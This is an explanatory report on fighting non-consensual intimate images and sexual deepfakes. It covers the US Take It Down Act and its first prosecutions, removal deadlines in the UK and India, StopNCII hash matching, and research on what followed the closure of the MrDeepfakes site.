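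None of the seven platforms gave Harlan and colleagues a clear timetable for handling a report or a way to ask questions. While a report is pending, TikTok and X hide the post only from the person who reported it. She no longer has to see it, but she may think it has been removed, and she would presumably need a friend or a second account to check. X has defended limiting a post's reach as a compromise between leaving it up and taking it down. Harlan and colleagues reply that hiding the post from one person treats her as the only one it harms, and they want platforms to remove reported images first and verify afterwards.

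The interviews give that proposal some support. Tumblr took two weeks to remove one woman's photo, and by then users had downloaded it and spread it to other sites. Opponents object, as Meta did to the Oversight Board, that some reports are mistaken or malicious. Harlan and colleagues cite figures that support their opponents' case: between October and December 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of Meta's actions over adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 items. Most of those actions did not follow reports of intimate images, and the people who appealed probably had the strongest cases, but the restorations show how often a platform can remove the wrong thing. Removing images first is easier to defend if someone reviews the decision within a day or so and the poster can appeal.

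The participant with the stolen Snapchat photos was glad when Google wrote to say which links it had removed and which it had not, because they then knew where to try again. Lawyers got faster answers from platforms and took over some of the work, but few participants could afford a lawyer. Even with one, a woman needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who had been messaging people she knew.

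Li and colleagues asked how long it took before each person could stop reporting. Three were done within a day, four took months and three took between one and three years. Two were still reporting when the researchers spoke to them, and the study gives no time for the other. Images could still be online after a person stopped reporting, and some participants had decided not to look for new copies.

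## The US Take It Down Act: a 48-hour deadline for removal

In 2024, a platform that ignored a woman's report of a fake nude usually broke only its own rules. Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent has been a federal crime in the United States since 19 May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

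### The crime of publishing

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists what a prosecutor must prove. For a lifelike computer-made image of an adult, which the Act calls a digital forgery, the defendant must have knowingly published it online without that person's consent. The image must not show something the person had already chosen to expose in a public or commercial setting, and it must not be a matter of public concern. The defendant must also have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the image fooled anyone.

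For a real photograph, the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person pictured expected privacy. Whether the image is real or fake, agreeing to its creation or sending it to one person does not count as consent to its publication.

Publishing an image carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18, and courts must order offenders to compensate victims. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime. The Act does not criminalize making a fake and keeping it, so it offers nothing to the women McGlynn and Toparlak describe, who experienced the making itself as an assault, unless the maker publishes the fake or threatens to.

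### What a platform has to do

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, including messages, videos and games. It also applies to any site that publishes non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. Broadband providers and email are exempt, and so are most sites that choose their own content and offer comments only as an extra.

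A request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

The person shown can send the removal request herself or authorise someone else to send it. X's old form for reporting non-consensual nudity included official identification, but the Act's list of what a request must contain does not.

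The list also has no item about whether the image is synthetic. On the first day of enforcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, told businesses that the duty covers intimate images "real or fake" (FTC, 2026). Neither the victim nor the platform therefore has to determine whether the image is real. The removal duty also doesn't repeat the requirement that a forgery be lifelike, so a victim could argue that a platform must remove even a crude fake that was legal to post.

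The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, which broadly requires the image to show exposed private parts or sexual acts. The video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, which the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove, would probably not meet that definition.

Once a platform has a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies", which X did not do in the 2024 audit. This arguably doesn't cover a cropped version, and it certainly doesn't cover a new fake made from the same photograph. Victims must send a separate request to each site, and the Act has no provision for blocking later uploads. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear and advises platforms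 to consider perceptual, or "soft", hashing for altered copies.

A platform that does not comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring a hundred would cost about $5.3 million, which is negligible for Meta but could put a small forum out of business. Under the Act, the victim cannot sue the platform and can only complain to the FTC.

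The Act's removal process resembles the copyright notices that worked well on X in 2024, but it differs in ways that matter to both victims and the people they report.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown, or someone she authorises |
| What the sender claims | Ownership of the picture | That publication was not consensual |
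| Deadline | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Copies | Those the notice identifies | The one in the request and known identical copies |
| Poster's right to reply | A counter-notice can get the material restored | None in the Act |
| Knowingly false claims | The sender can be liable for damages | No penalty in the Act |
| Who acts against the platform | The copyright owner, in court | The FTC |

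A woman whose abuser took the photograph is better off under the new law, as the second column shows. Under the Act, she doesn't have to own the picture or give a street address.

### Letters, forms and missing figures

In the week before the removal duty took effect, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to remind 15 companies of it, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X. When it took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can complain about a platform that ignored a valid removal request or offers no way to make one.

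A day later the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal. Orrick notes that the letters were not formal findings and that the FTC did not name the companies. Even full compliance would have a limited effect, because a boy who uploads a classmate's photo gets the fake back as a file, and her request could delete only copies still on the site.

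Most of the large platforms had a form by the deadline, though some forms were hard to find or use. Indicator found no way to report a fake nude on Bluesky, a social network, without an account, which would shut out anyone who had closed hers, like the woman in the Instagram video. TikTok's dedicated option was on a web form, not in the app. Instagram's reporting menu had a small note at the bottom that led to a form elsewhere. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results.

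The FTC also wants platforms to give each request a number and send status updates. This would partly answer Harlan and colleagues' complaint about the lack of timetables and create a record that an investigator could check.

No outcome data exist yet. By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have published a count of complaints or announced a case against any platform under the Act, and no court appeared to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to the removal duty. The agency was still inviting complaints in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). The apparent lack of cases could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations take longer than six months, or that victims give up before they complain. The public evidence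 doesn't favor any of these explanations.

Platforms could publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject and how long removal takes, but the Act doesn't require them to. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates worry about inconsistent decisions and about posts that stay up without explanation. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, told Axios that the FTC might bring some transparency through a high-profile case.

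Some sites may never comply, because a site that exists to host deepfakes has little reason to remove them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* reports that the forum that appeared to ignore copyright notices also appeared to ignore Take It Down requests, while 4chan gave instructions for sending one. The study came out in February 2026, before the removal duty began, so the forum may have changed its practice since.

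### The first prosecutions

More is known about the criminal part of the Act. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with nude images, some real and some AI-made. He sent one victim's co-workers pornographic deepfakes of her with her father.

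In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck describes how the woman who first went to the police could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched, and the body was unlike hers. The images still reached her mother and, later, a colleague. Meanwhile she was confiding in Strahler, who was posing as a sympathetic friend and offered to keep his phone on for her.

Local police arrested Strahler within days, and he was ordered not to contact her. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. Three months later the messages started again, and the FBI arrested him in June 2025, a few weeks after the Act became law. He pleaded guilty in April 2026. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

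The new law accounts for little of the headline number. Strahler's offence under the Act carries at most two years in prison, and he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether fakes with visible flaws were lifelike enough to count as forgeries. The removal duty could have dealt with the images he posted on an adult site, but not those he sent directly to people's phones.

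In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men, who are presumed innocent. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, alleges that one man published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, with millions of total views, and that the other published about 113 albums showing some 50 women, with nearly a million views. Beck reports that one of these albums started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. The albums went up during the year after the Act became law, so if the allegations are true, the threat of prison did not deter either man, and the albums had drawn those views before the arrests.

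Beck concludes that the Act gives prosecutors a useful tool against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but doubts how well it will work against an individual ex-boyfriend or classmate. The three prosecutions Beck had found by July 2026 fit that judgment. The removal requirement is supposed to help victims whose cases prosecutors are unlikely to take up.

### How many views a deadline can prevent

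The share of a picture's views that removal prevents depends on how soon the picture comes down and how quickly its views tail off. Suppose half of all the views it would ever get if left up arrive in the first *h* hours (the half-life), half of the rest in the next *h* hours, and so on. Removing the picture *T* hours after posting then prevents a share of 2^(−T/h) of those views.

Removing a picture exactly 48 hours after posting prevents about 0.4% of its views if its viewing rate has a half-life of six hours, because eight half-lives have passed and only 1/256 of the views are still to come. Removal prevents 50% of the views if the half-life is 48 hours, and 91% if it is two weeks.

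The 48 hours start when removal is requested, so if a woman discovers the picture after a week and reports it at once, the platform can remove it nine days after it went up and still comply with the law. The table gives the share of views prevented in four situations.

| Half-life | Reported at once, removed in 2 hours | Reported at once, removed in 48 hours | Reported after a week, removed in 2 hours | Reported after a week, removed in 48 hours |
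|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 79% | 0.4% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 48 hours | 97% | 50% | 9% | 4% |
| Two weeks | Over 99% | 91% | 70% | 64% |

Only near-immediate removal helps if the audience moves on within a day, but even a late removal prevents most of the views if people keep looking for weeks. The last row suggests that lawmakers may pay too much attention to the deadline. For a picture with a two-week half-life that the victim finds after a week, cutting the deadline from 48 hours to two hours raises the share of views prevented from 64% to 70%. Keeping the 48-hour deadline but helping her find the picture on the first day after posting would raise it to 86%.

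These figures assume a single copy, a steady decline and no reposts or saved files. They also weight every view equally, although one view by a woman's employer may do more damage than a thousand by strangers.

Scott Graffius, an American consultant, estimated in 2022 that the half-life of a post was about 24 minutes on Twitter, 20 hours on Instagram and nearly nine days on YouTube. At those rates, removing a post after 48 hours would prevent almost none of its engagement on Twitter, 19% on Instagram and 85% on YouTube. Graffius measured engagement, such as likes and comments, with ordinary posts. Sexual deepfakes may well behave differently, because people find them on adult sites by searching for a name, and those searches can go on for years.

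Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about fast platforms. They modelled a European Union system in which trusted organisations flag harmful posts and platforms have 24 hours to remove them. In their model, each post can set off others, so deleting one also prevents the reposts and replies it would have provoked. Content that provokes many of these circulates much longer than a typical post, and they found that removing the most harmful content within a day could reduce harm even on Twitter. They did not measure the effects of actual deletions. The benefit also depends on stopping the spread early, which is harder if people have already saved the picture and posted it on other sites, where the first platform's removal has no effect.

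### Deadlines in the UK and India

The British government announced in February 2026 that it would also require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or have their services blocked in the UK. The government also wanted to let victims report an image once instead of contacting each platform in turn. That may help someone whose picture is on several sites more than a shorter deadline would.

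India sets a much shorter deadline. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint about nude or sexual images of them. The rule also covers impersonation, including morphed pictures, so it applies to some fakes that the American definition leaves out. A two-hour deadline can prevent most views of a picture with a six-hour half-life if the victim sees it almost as soon as it appears. But reviewers have very little time to check whether a complaint is genuine, and a platform that receives thousands of complaints will probably let software decide.

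### False reports and lawful images

Many critics of the American law accept its purpose but object to its removal process and the incentives it creates. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls non-consensual imagery "a serious and gendered harm" and the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Leaving up an image after a valid request can cost a platform $53,088, while the Act does not penalize a platform for taking down a lawful image in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She fears that people will use false requests against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he intended to use the law for himself.

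There is no direct evidence yet on how often this happens or, for the same reason, on how often the Act helps. The indirect evidence supports the critics, since X accepted copyright notices from invented women and Meta restored adult images on appeal.

The Act's defenders can point out that Section 230 already gave American platforms wide freedom to delete what they like, so the immunity for good-faith removals changes less than it seems to. The pressure to remove content comes from the penalty. The immunity also applies only where the facts make an unlawful publication apparent. If a politician sends a request about an unflattering article, the platform can refuse it as invalid because the article contains no intimate image. This protects political speech better than it protects sex workers, whose pictures do meet the definition. In their case the only dispute is about consent, and the platform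 may have only the requester's word.

The Act's lack of an appeal is a gap, but copying the copyright procedure would be a poor way to fill it. Under copyright law, a poster who sends a counter-notice can usually get the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. An abuser could use the same step to force his victim to sue him or see the picture return. The Act does not stop a platform from removing an image within 48 hours and then letting the poster request human review, and Orrick advises companies to tell both sides what they have decided. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* calls for platforms to do more than the law's minimum and to be more open about how they handle complaints. It also warns that abusive requests could discredit the Act as a response to sexual abuse. A count of images restored after review would show how large the problem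 is.

Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to be lenient with platforms close to the administration, particularly X, while companies with weaker political ties hurry to appear compliant. Nobody can test that prediction until there is a public case against a platform.

### Private and disappearing messages

The FTC counts messaging apps among the services that must comply, and the Act makes no exception for encrypted ones. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message, so the company cannot search for an image or its copies. Civil liberties groups feared that companies would weaken encryption to avoid penalties. The Act's wording gives those companies a defence, since a request must contain enough information to locate the image, and the company need only make reasonable efforts to remove "known" copies. A company that cannot see any pictures might therefore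 comply by doing very little, which would keep users' messages private but would not help the victim.

Private groups make removal requests difficult even without encryption, because the person depicted is usually not a member. Indicator points out that many synthetic nudes circulate in these groups as disappearing messages that the victim never sees. Somebody in the group could tell her and, with her authorisation, send the request. This is risky among schoolchildren, because a pupil who takes a screenshot as evidence may be copying illegal sexual material of a minor.

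In December 2025, the Associated Press reported a case of this kind at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Boys had been sharing AI-made nudes of girls on Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after the recipient views them. The girls told a guidance counsellor and a sheriff's deputy, but the adults could not find the pictures, and the principal doubted that they existed. That afternoon, on the school bus, a 13-year-old girl saw a classmate showing one of them to a friend. She attacked a boy, and the school sent her to an alternative school for more than ten weeks. Investigators eventually established that there were fake nudes of eight girls and two adults. The sheriff's office charged two boys but not the 13-year-old.

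The removal duty was not yet in force, but it would have made little difference. The girls had no link to include in a request, and Snapchat had deleted the messages before anyone could have acted on one. The girls needed an adult to believe that the pictures existed, which no detector could have shown without a file. Nobody at the school had mistaken the pictures for real ones, so the girls did not need to prove that they were fake.

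## StopNCII: blocking copies of a known image

Under the Take It Down Act, a woman has to contact each site separately, and a platform's duty to remove "known identical copies" does not stop later uploads. StopNCII, a free service that opened in late 2021, lets her have the picture blocked on several platforms at once, sometimes before anyone has posted it. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, runs the service and developed it with Meta.

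### From picture to fingerprint

The victim selects up to 20 pictures or videos at a time on her own phone or computer. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, software on her device computes a hash of each one and sends only the hash to the charity. She has to be the person shown, over 18 in the picture, and nude, partly nude or in a sexual situation. She doesn't have to give a name or an email address. She gets a case number and a PIN, which let her check or withdraw the case. If she loses them, the charity can't help her, because it has no record of which case is hers.

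Participating companies receive the hashes and compare them with what their users upload. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, a company that finds a match checks the picture against its own rules before acting, so a match does not guarantee removal. The victim can delete her copy once the hash exists.

She can also hash her photographs as soon as a former partner threatens to post them, whereas a removal request has to wait until a picture is online. The domestic abuse charity Refuge supports blocking at upload because every minute that an image stays up causes harm.

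StopNCII accepts deepfakes on the same terms as photographs, because a copy matches whether a camera or an AI model made the original.

### How close a match has to be

For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, an exact or "hard" hash, so trimming one second from a clip prevents a match. For photographs, it uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, perceptual or "soft" hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike.

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from the UK's communications regulator, illustrates the idea with a simplified hash. Software checks whether each part of the picture is brighter or darker than the average and records a 1 or a 0. The example's 25-digit hash is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. To compare two hashes, software counts the positions where the digits differ, called the Hamming distance, and reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

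Suppose a platform holds that hash and receives four uploads, with the invented hashes below.

| Upload | Hash | Digits that differ | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture, saved at lower quality | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011 | 1 | Match | Match |
| Same picture, with a plain strip across the bottom | 01000 01010 01010 01111 00000 | 4 | Missed | Match |
| Same picture, cropped so that everything moves one square left | 10000 10100 10100 11110 10110 | 15 | Missed | Missed |
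| A different woman in a similar pose | 01100 01010 01110 01110 11011 | 3 | No match | False match |

The stricter threshold catches one of the three copies and flags nothing else. The looser one catches two of the three but also flags a stranger's picture. Loosening the threshold therefore raises recall, the share of copies caught, from a third to two thirds, and lowers precision, the share of matches that are correct, from 100% to two thirds. Catching the cropped copy would take a threshold of 15, which is too loose to be useful because two unrelated 25-digit hashes differ in only 12 or 13 places on average.

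Longer hashes make it easier to choose a threshold. PDQ, which Meta published for anyone to use, produces 256 binary digits, and Meta's documentation recommends counting two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31. If the digits of two unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, they would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match at 31 is practically impossible. False matches come mostly from different pictures with similar layouts.

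The *FAQ* warns that cropping a picture, adding a filter or clipping a video can still prevent a match, and that the victim then has to hash the edited version separately. For videos, it suggests also hashing a few screenshots.

### Two million hashes

By late 2025, StopNCII had supported over 785,000 cases and was protecting 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). There are fewer victims than cases because one person may need several. A woman with 50 pictures needs at least three cases, and she needs another each time she finds a new picture because she can't add it to an existing case.

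By the charity's count, platforms had recorded 37,772 uploads that matched a hash and turned out to be non-consensual intimate images by the end of August 2025, when the list held about 1.85 million hashes. That is one match for every 49 hashes. Some threats were probably never carried out, and some pictures were posted in edited form or on sites that don't check the list, so the ratio doesn't show how often the system missed a picture. Blocking an upload is still better than removing it quickly, because nobody sees the picture on that platform.

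Search engines use the list differently. Microsoft's Bing leaves matching pictures out of its image results, and Microsoft said it had acted on 268,899 images by August 2024. That is seven times the number of confirmed matches on all platforms a year later, so the two figures must measure different things. Leaving a picture out of search results doesn't remove it from the site that hosts it, but it does help a woman whose prospective employer looks her up by name.

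Google was slower. The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reports that in September 2025 it was testing the hashes and expected to use them within months. Late that year, SWGfL listed 17 services as partners, including Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, OnlyFans and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Google was not on the list, nor were Telegram, Discord, 4chan or the dating app Bumble, which had joined in 2022.

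The work involved is a weak excuse for not joining StopNCII. OnlyFans' chief executive, Keily Blair, told a British parliamentary committee that the first phase took about 80 hours of engineering time and that upkeep takes four or five hours a month. Companies can also become *Approved Participants*, which use the hashes without a full partner's other commitments.

Meta keeps its own lists, called Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers decide that a picture breaks Meta's rules, they can add its hash to a bank, and software then removes later copies. That is how Facebook caught the American nude that the Oversight Board reviewed in 2024. Meta did not bank the Indian nude until the Board asked why it hadn't. According to the Board, Meta replied that press reports had prompted it to bank the American picture and that there were none about the Indian one. Images of private women rarely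 get press coverage, so the Board feared that these women would have to find and report every copy themselves.

### Pictures of people under 18

StopNCII sends anyone who was under 18 in the picture to Take It Down, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. The service shares its name with the American law but is separate from the rights that law gives victims. NCMEC says people anywhere in the world can use it, including adults whose pictures date from childhood. It makes the hash without asking for personal information, but the user must have the image on their device.

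Britain has its own service, Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, and analysts confirmed child sexual abuse imagery in 1,175 of them, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed somebody had faked the picture, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures are based on what the children believed, and some of the pictures may be photographs altered without AI.

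Analysts can check sexual images of children because these are illegal regardless of consent. A nude image of an adult doesn't show whether she agreed to its publication, which is the main difficulty with lists of adult images.

### New fakes, other sites and missing files

If somebody generates ten nudes from the same holiday photo, the hash of one will usually not match those of the other nine, because the pose, lighting and background differ. Fortune (2026) makes the same point about AI-made child abuse images. Ding and colleagues note that a nudify app can produce a new fake within minutes, so an abuser can make pictures faster than a victim can hash them. StopNCII works best against repeated sharing of the same file, which is common with leaked photographs and with deepfakes that people collect and trade.

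The service covers only the public areas of participating platforms. It can't block images in encrypted chats, where many fakes of schoolgirls and colleagues first circulate, or on sites dedicated to deepfakes, which don't participate.

It also requires the victim to know that the picture exists and to have a copy, which is harder with fakes than with real photographs. A woman who took a nude selfie probably has it on her phone and can hash it before it leaks. With a deepfake, she usually hears about it from someone who has seen it and then has to obtain the file, perhaps from the site hosting it. The girls in Thibodaux, whose classmates shared fake nudes in disappearing messages, could not have used any such service. A friend who does have the file can't submit it for her, because only the person shown may open a case. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short,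 survivors say*, survivors complain that women are still "expected to find images of themselves".

Platforms could spare victims some of this work by sharing hashes of the images they remove. In late 2025 Meta said it would soon start doing so through StopNCII, so that reporting an image on Instagram could also get it blocked on Reddit, even if the woman pictured never had the file. SWGfL has proposed a register of hashes that a regulator would oversee and all platforms would have to use. Harlan and colleagues also call for shared infrastructure to detect and remove images across platforms. One of the three, Cailin Crockett, has worked as a consultant for StopNCII.

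The *FAQ* advises people whose picture is already online to report it to the platform first and to hash it as well. SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline makes these reports for people in the UK. According to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*, the helpline reported over 20,800 images that year, and more than 94% were removed.

### Searching for a face instead

Software that searches for a person's face rather than a particular picture can find fakes she has never seen. It converts the face into a list of measurements and looks for faces with similar measurements. The threshold for a match involves the same tradeoff between missed and false matches.

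YouTube has offered a tool of this kind, likeness detection, to creators in its Partner Program since October 2025. A creator submits a government ID and a short video of her face. YouTube then looks for that face in newly uploaded videos and shows her the ones that may contain an AI-made version of it. She can file a complaint about any of them, and YouTube decides whether to remove them. The tool can also flag genuine clips of her, because a face match doesn't show that the footage is fake.

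Likeness detection could help a woman whose abuser keeps generating new pictures, but it is less private than StopNCII, which doesn't need her name. She has to give a company her identity document and a video scan of her face. Privacy specialists objected that Google's terms might allow it to train AI on these videos, and YouTube replied that it uses them only to verify identity and run the tool. The software must also measure the faces of people who never enrolled but appear in the videos it searches. Without an identity check, a stalker could use it to find a woman who is trying to stay hidden. The Oversight Board had similar concerns when it rejected face search for Meta.

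### The UK's hash-matching rule

The UK now expects many platforms to use hash matching. Ofcom, which recommends StopNCII's list, announced the decision in May 2026, and the change to its code of practice took effect on 30 September. Companies that don't use hash matching must prove that they limit the spread of these images by equally effective means. Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme three weeks before the deadline and warned of fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

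Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the rule to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. It also applies the rule to the largest services at medium risk. Platforms must check existing pictures as well as new uploads. When a platform learns of an abusive image missing from its list, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash, which helps victims who have no copy of it. A parallel measure covers large search engines.

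The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objects that nobody verifies the pictures behind StopNCII's hashes. Its *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025) describes a high risk of abuse, because somebody could hash a news photograph or a rival's lawful picture and have platforms block it. The group also opposes scanning users' posts more generally, because it expects automated systems to remove lawful speech.

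Ofcom addresses the risk of misuse through human review. It calls a hash unverified if, when the hash was added to the list, nobody had determined that the picture was intimate image abuse. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform must treat the match only as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. Platforms must also try to get mistaken hashes removed, review their threshold at least every six months and keep a written record of how they balanced precision against recall. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) adds that platforms will probably need more review when they loosen the threshold or rely on unverified hashes. SWGfL says it has no evidence of malicious use and no partner has complained about false matches.

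These safeguards would probably stop someone from blocking a news photograph, because a reviewer would see that it isn't intimate. They protect sex workers less well. A reviewer who sees only the picture may not be able to tell whether a performer sold it lawfully or a former partner leaked it. If someone maliciously hashes a performer's pictures, the performer may have to appeal and show that she agreed to their publication.

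The wider privacy objection is weaker against hash matching than against software that judges what a picture shows, because a hash check only compares each upload with a list and reveals nothing about pictures that don't match. Ofcom also limited the rule to content that users post publicly, so platforms don't have to scan private messages. SWGfL objected that the rule is too weak because it applies only "where technically feasible", which lets companies decide for themselves whether they have to comply.

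## MrDeepfakes: what happened after a major site closed

Sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes do not take part in hash matching, so another approach is to get them closed. The best-studied closure is MrDeepfakes, once the largest public site of its kind. It went offline in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Over the next five months, sexual fakes and requests for them became more common on other forums, although it is hard to say how much of the increase the closure caused.

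### The site and its trade

MrDeepfakes was the product of an earlier ban. In February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a forum with over 90,000 subscribers for swapping celebrities' faces into pornography, and MrDeepfakes opened about a week later. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues collected data from the site's public pages in late 2023 and counted 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Of the 1,942 people shown most often, 95.3% were women.

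Every visitor could tell from the site's name that the videos were fake, and Han and colleagues note that people who watch such videos often know this and do not care.

The site also had a forum where members could order a video. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones, and half of the paid requests that got a reply got it within 16 hours. Sellers who named a price asked for $87.50 on average, with prices from $1 to $1,500. Buyers and sellers usually agreed terms in private, so the public requests understate the trade. Members could also learn to make deepfakes on the forum, where more than half of the threads were about the tools.

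The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, which on Instagram meant people with over 100,000 followers. Of the 1,942 people depicted, 271 had far smaller followings or no online presence that the researchers could find. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of them little known. One buyer ordered a deepfake of someone they described as their partner, and later thanked the seller for making it from a few photos within a week.

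### Why the site went offline

On 5 May 2025 a notice replaced the site. According to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the notice said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that data loss made it impossible to continue, and that the site would not relaunch. 404 Media could not establish which company had withdrawn, or why (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*).

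The House vote may have alarmed the provider, but journalists were also investigating the people who ran the site. Bellingcat, an investigative group, was working with the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish outlets to identify a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure. Bellingcat (2025) thinks the closure was related to this investigation, because it came soon after the reporters asked him for comment. In 404 Media's *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins*, Bellingcat's Kolina Koltai talks about other sites that went down because of her work. However, Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the person behind MrDeepfakes, and the site stayed up for another four months. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence settles the matter.

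### Estimating what would have happened anyway

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, follows three other forums for 48 weeks, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. The authors name only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

- Website A has 2.7 million registered users and a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes", where most threads are about one named person.
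- Website B is an image site, running since at least 2006, on which users tag their own posts with categories such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- 4chan's "Adult Requests" board is a place to ask strangers to find or make sexual images. The authors read 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes of real people. Most of these seemed to concern private individuals, such as wives, coworkers and classmates.

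Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how much activity each deepfake section would have had without the House vote and the closure. They used synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for each section out of other categories on the same site. Simply comparing activity before and after the closure would mislead, because forums grow and shrink for many reasons.

They started with the ordinary pornographic categories, which the new law should have affected much less. A program then searched for the weighted mix of those categories that best matched the deepfake section's weekly numbers before the House vote on 28 April 2025. Suppose the best mix was three quarters of the "Amateur" count plus a quarter of the "Vintage" count. If "Amateur" then got 1,000 posts in a week and "Vintage" got 400, the deepfake section would be expected to get about 850. If it got 1,200, the estimated effect for that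 week would be 350 extra posts.

A gap like this could be chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary category, as if the events had targeted it. For every category, they compared the size of the prediction errors before and after the vote. On Website A, the deepfake section had the largest increase in error of 27 categories, which would happen by chance about once in 27 tries (p = 0.037). On 4chan, there were only ten boards to compare, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

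### Results on the three forums

| Forum and section | What the authors counted each week | Average gap from the estimate | Rank of the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, Fakes/AI/Deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
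| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had posted nothing in the previous two months. The extra posts equal about half of the section's average weekly total on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth in Website B's "AI-generated" category. Posts fell only under the "Celebrities" tag, and that fall was no more unusual than the changes in several ordinary categories.

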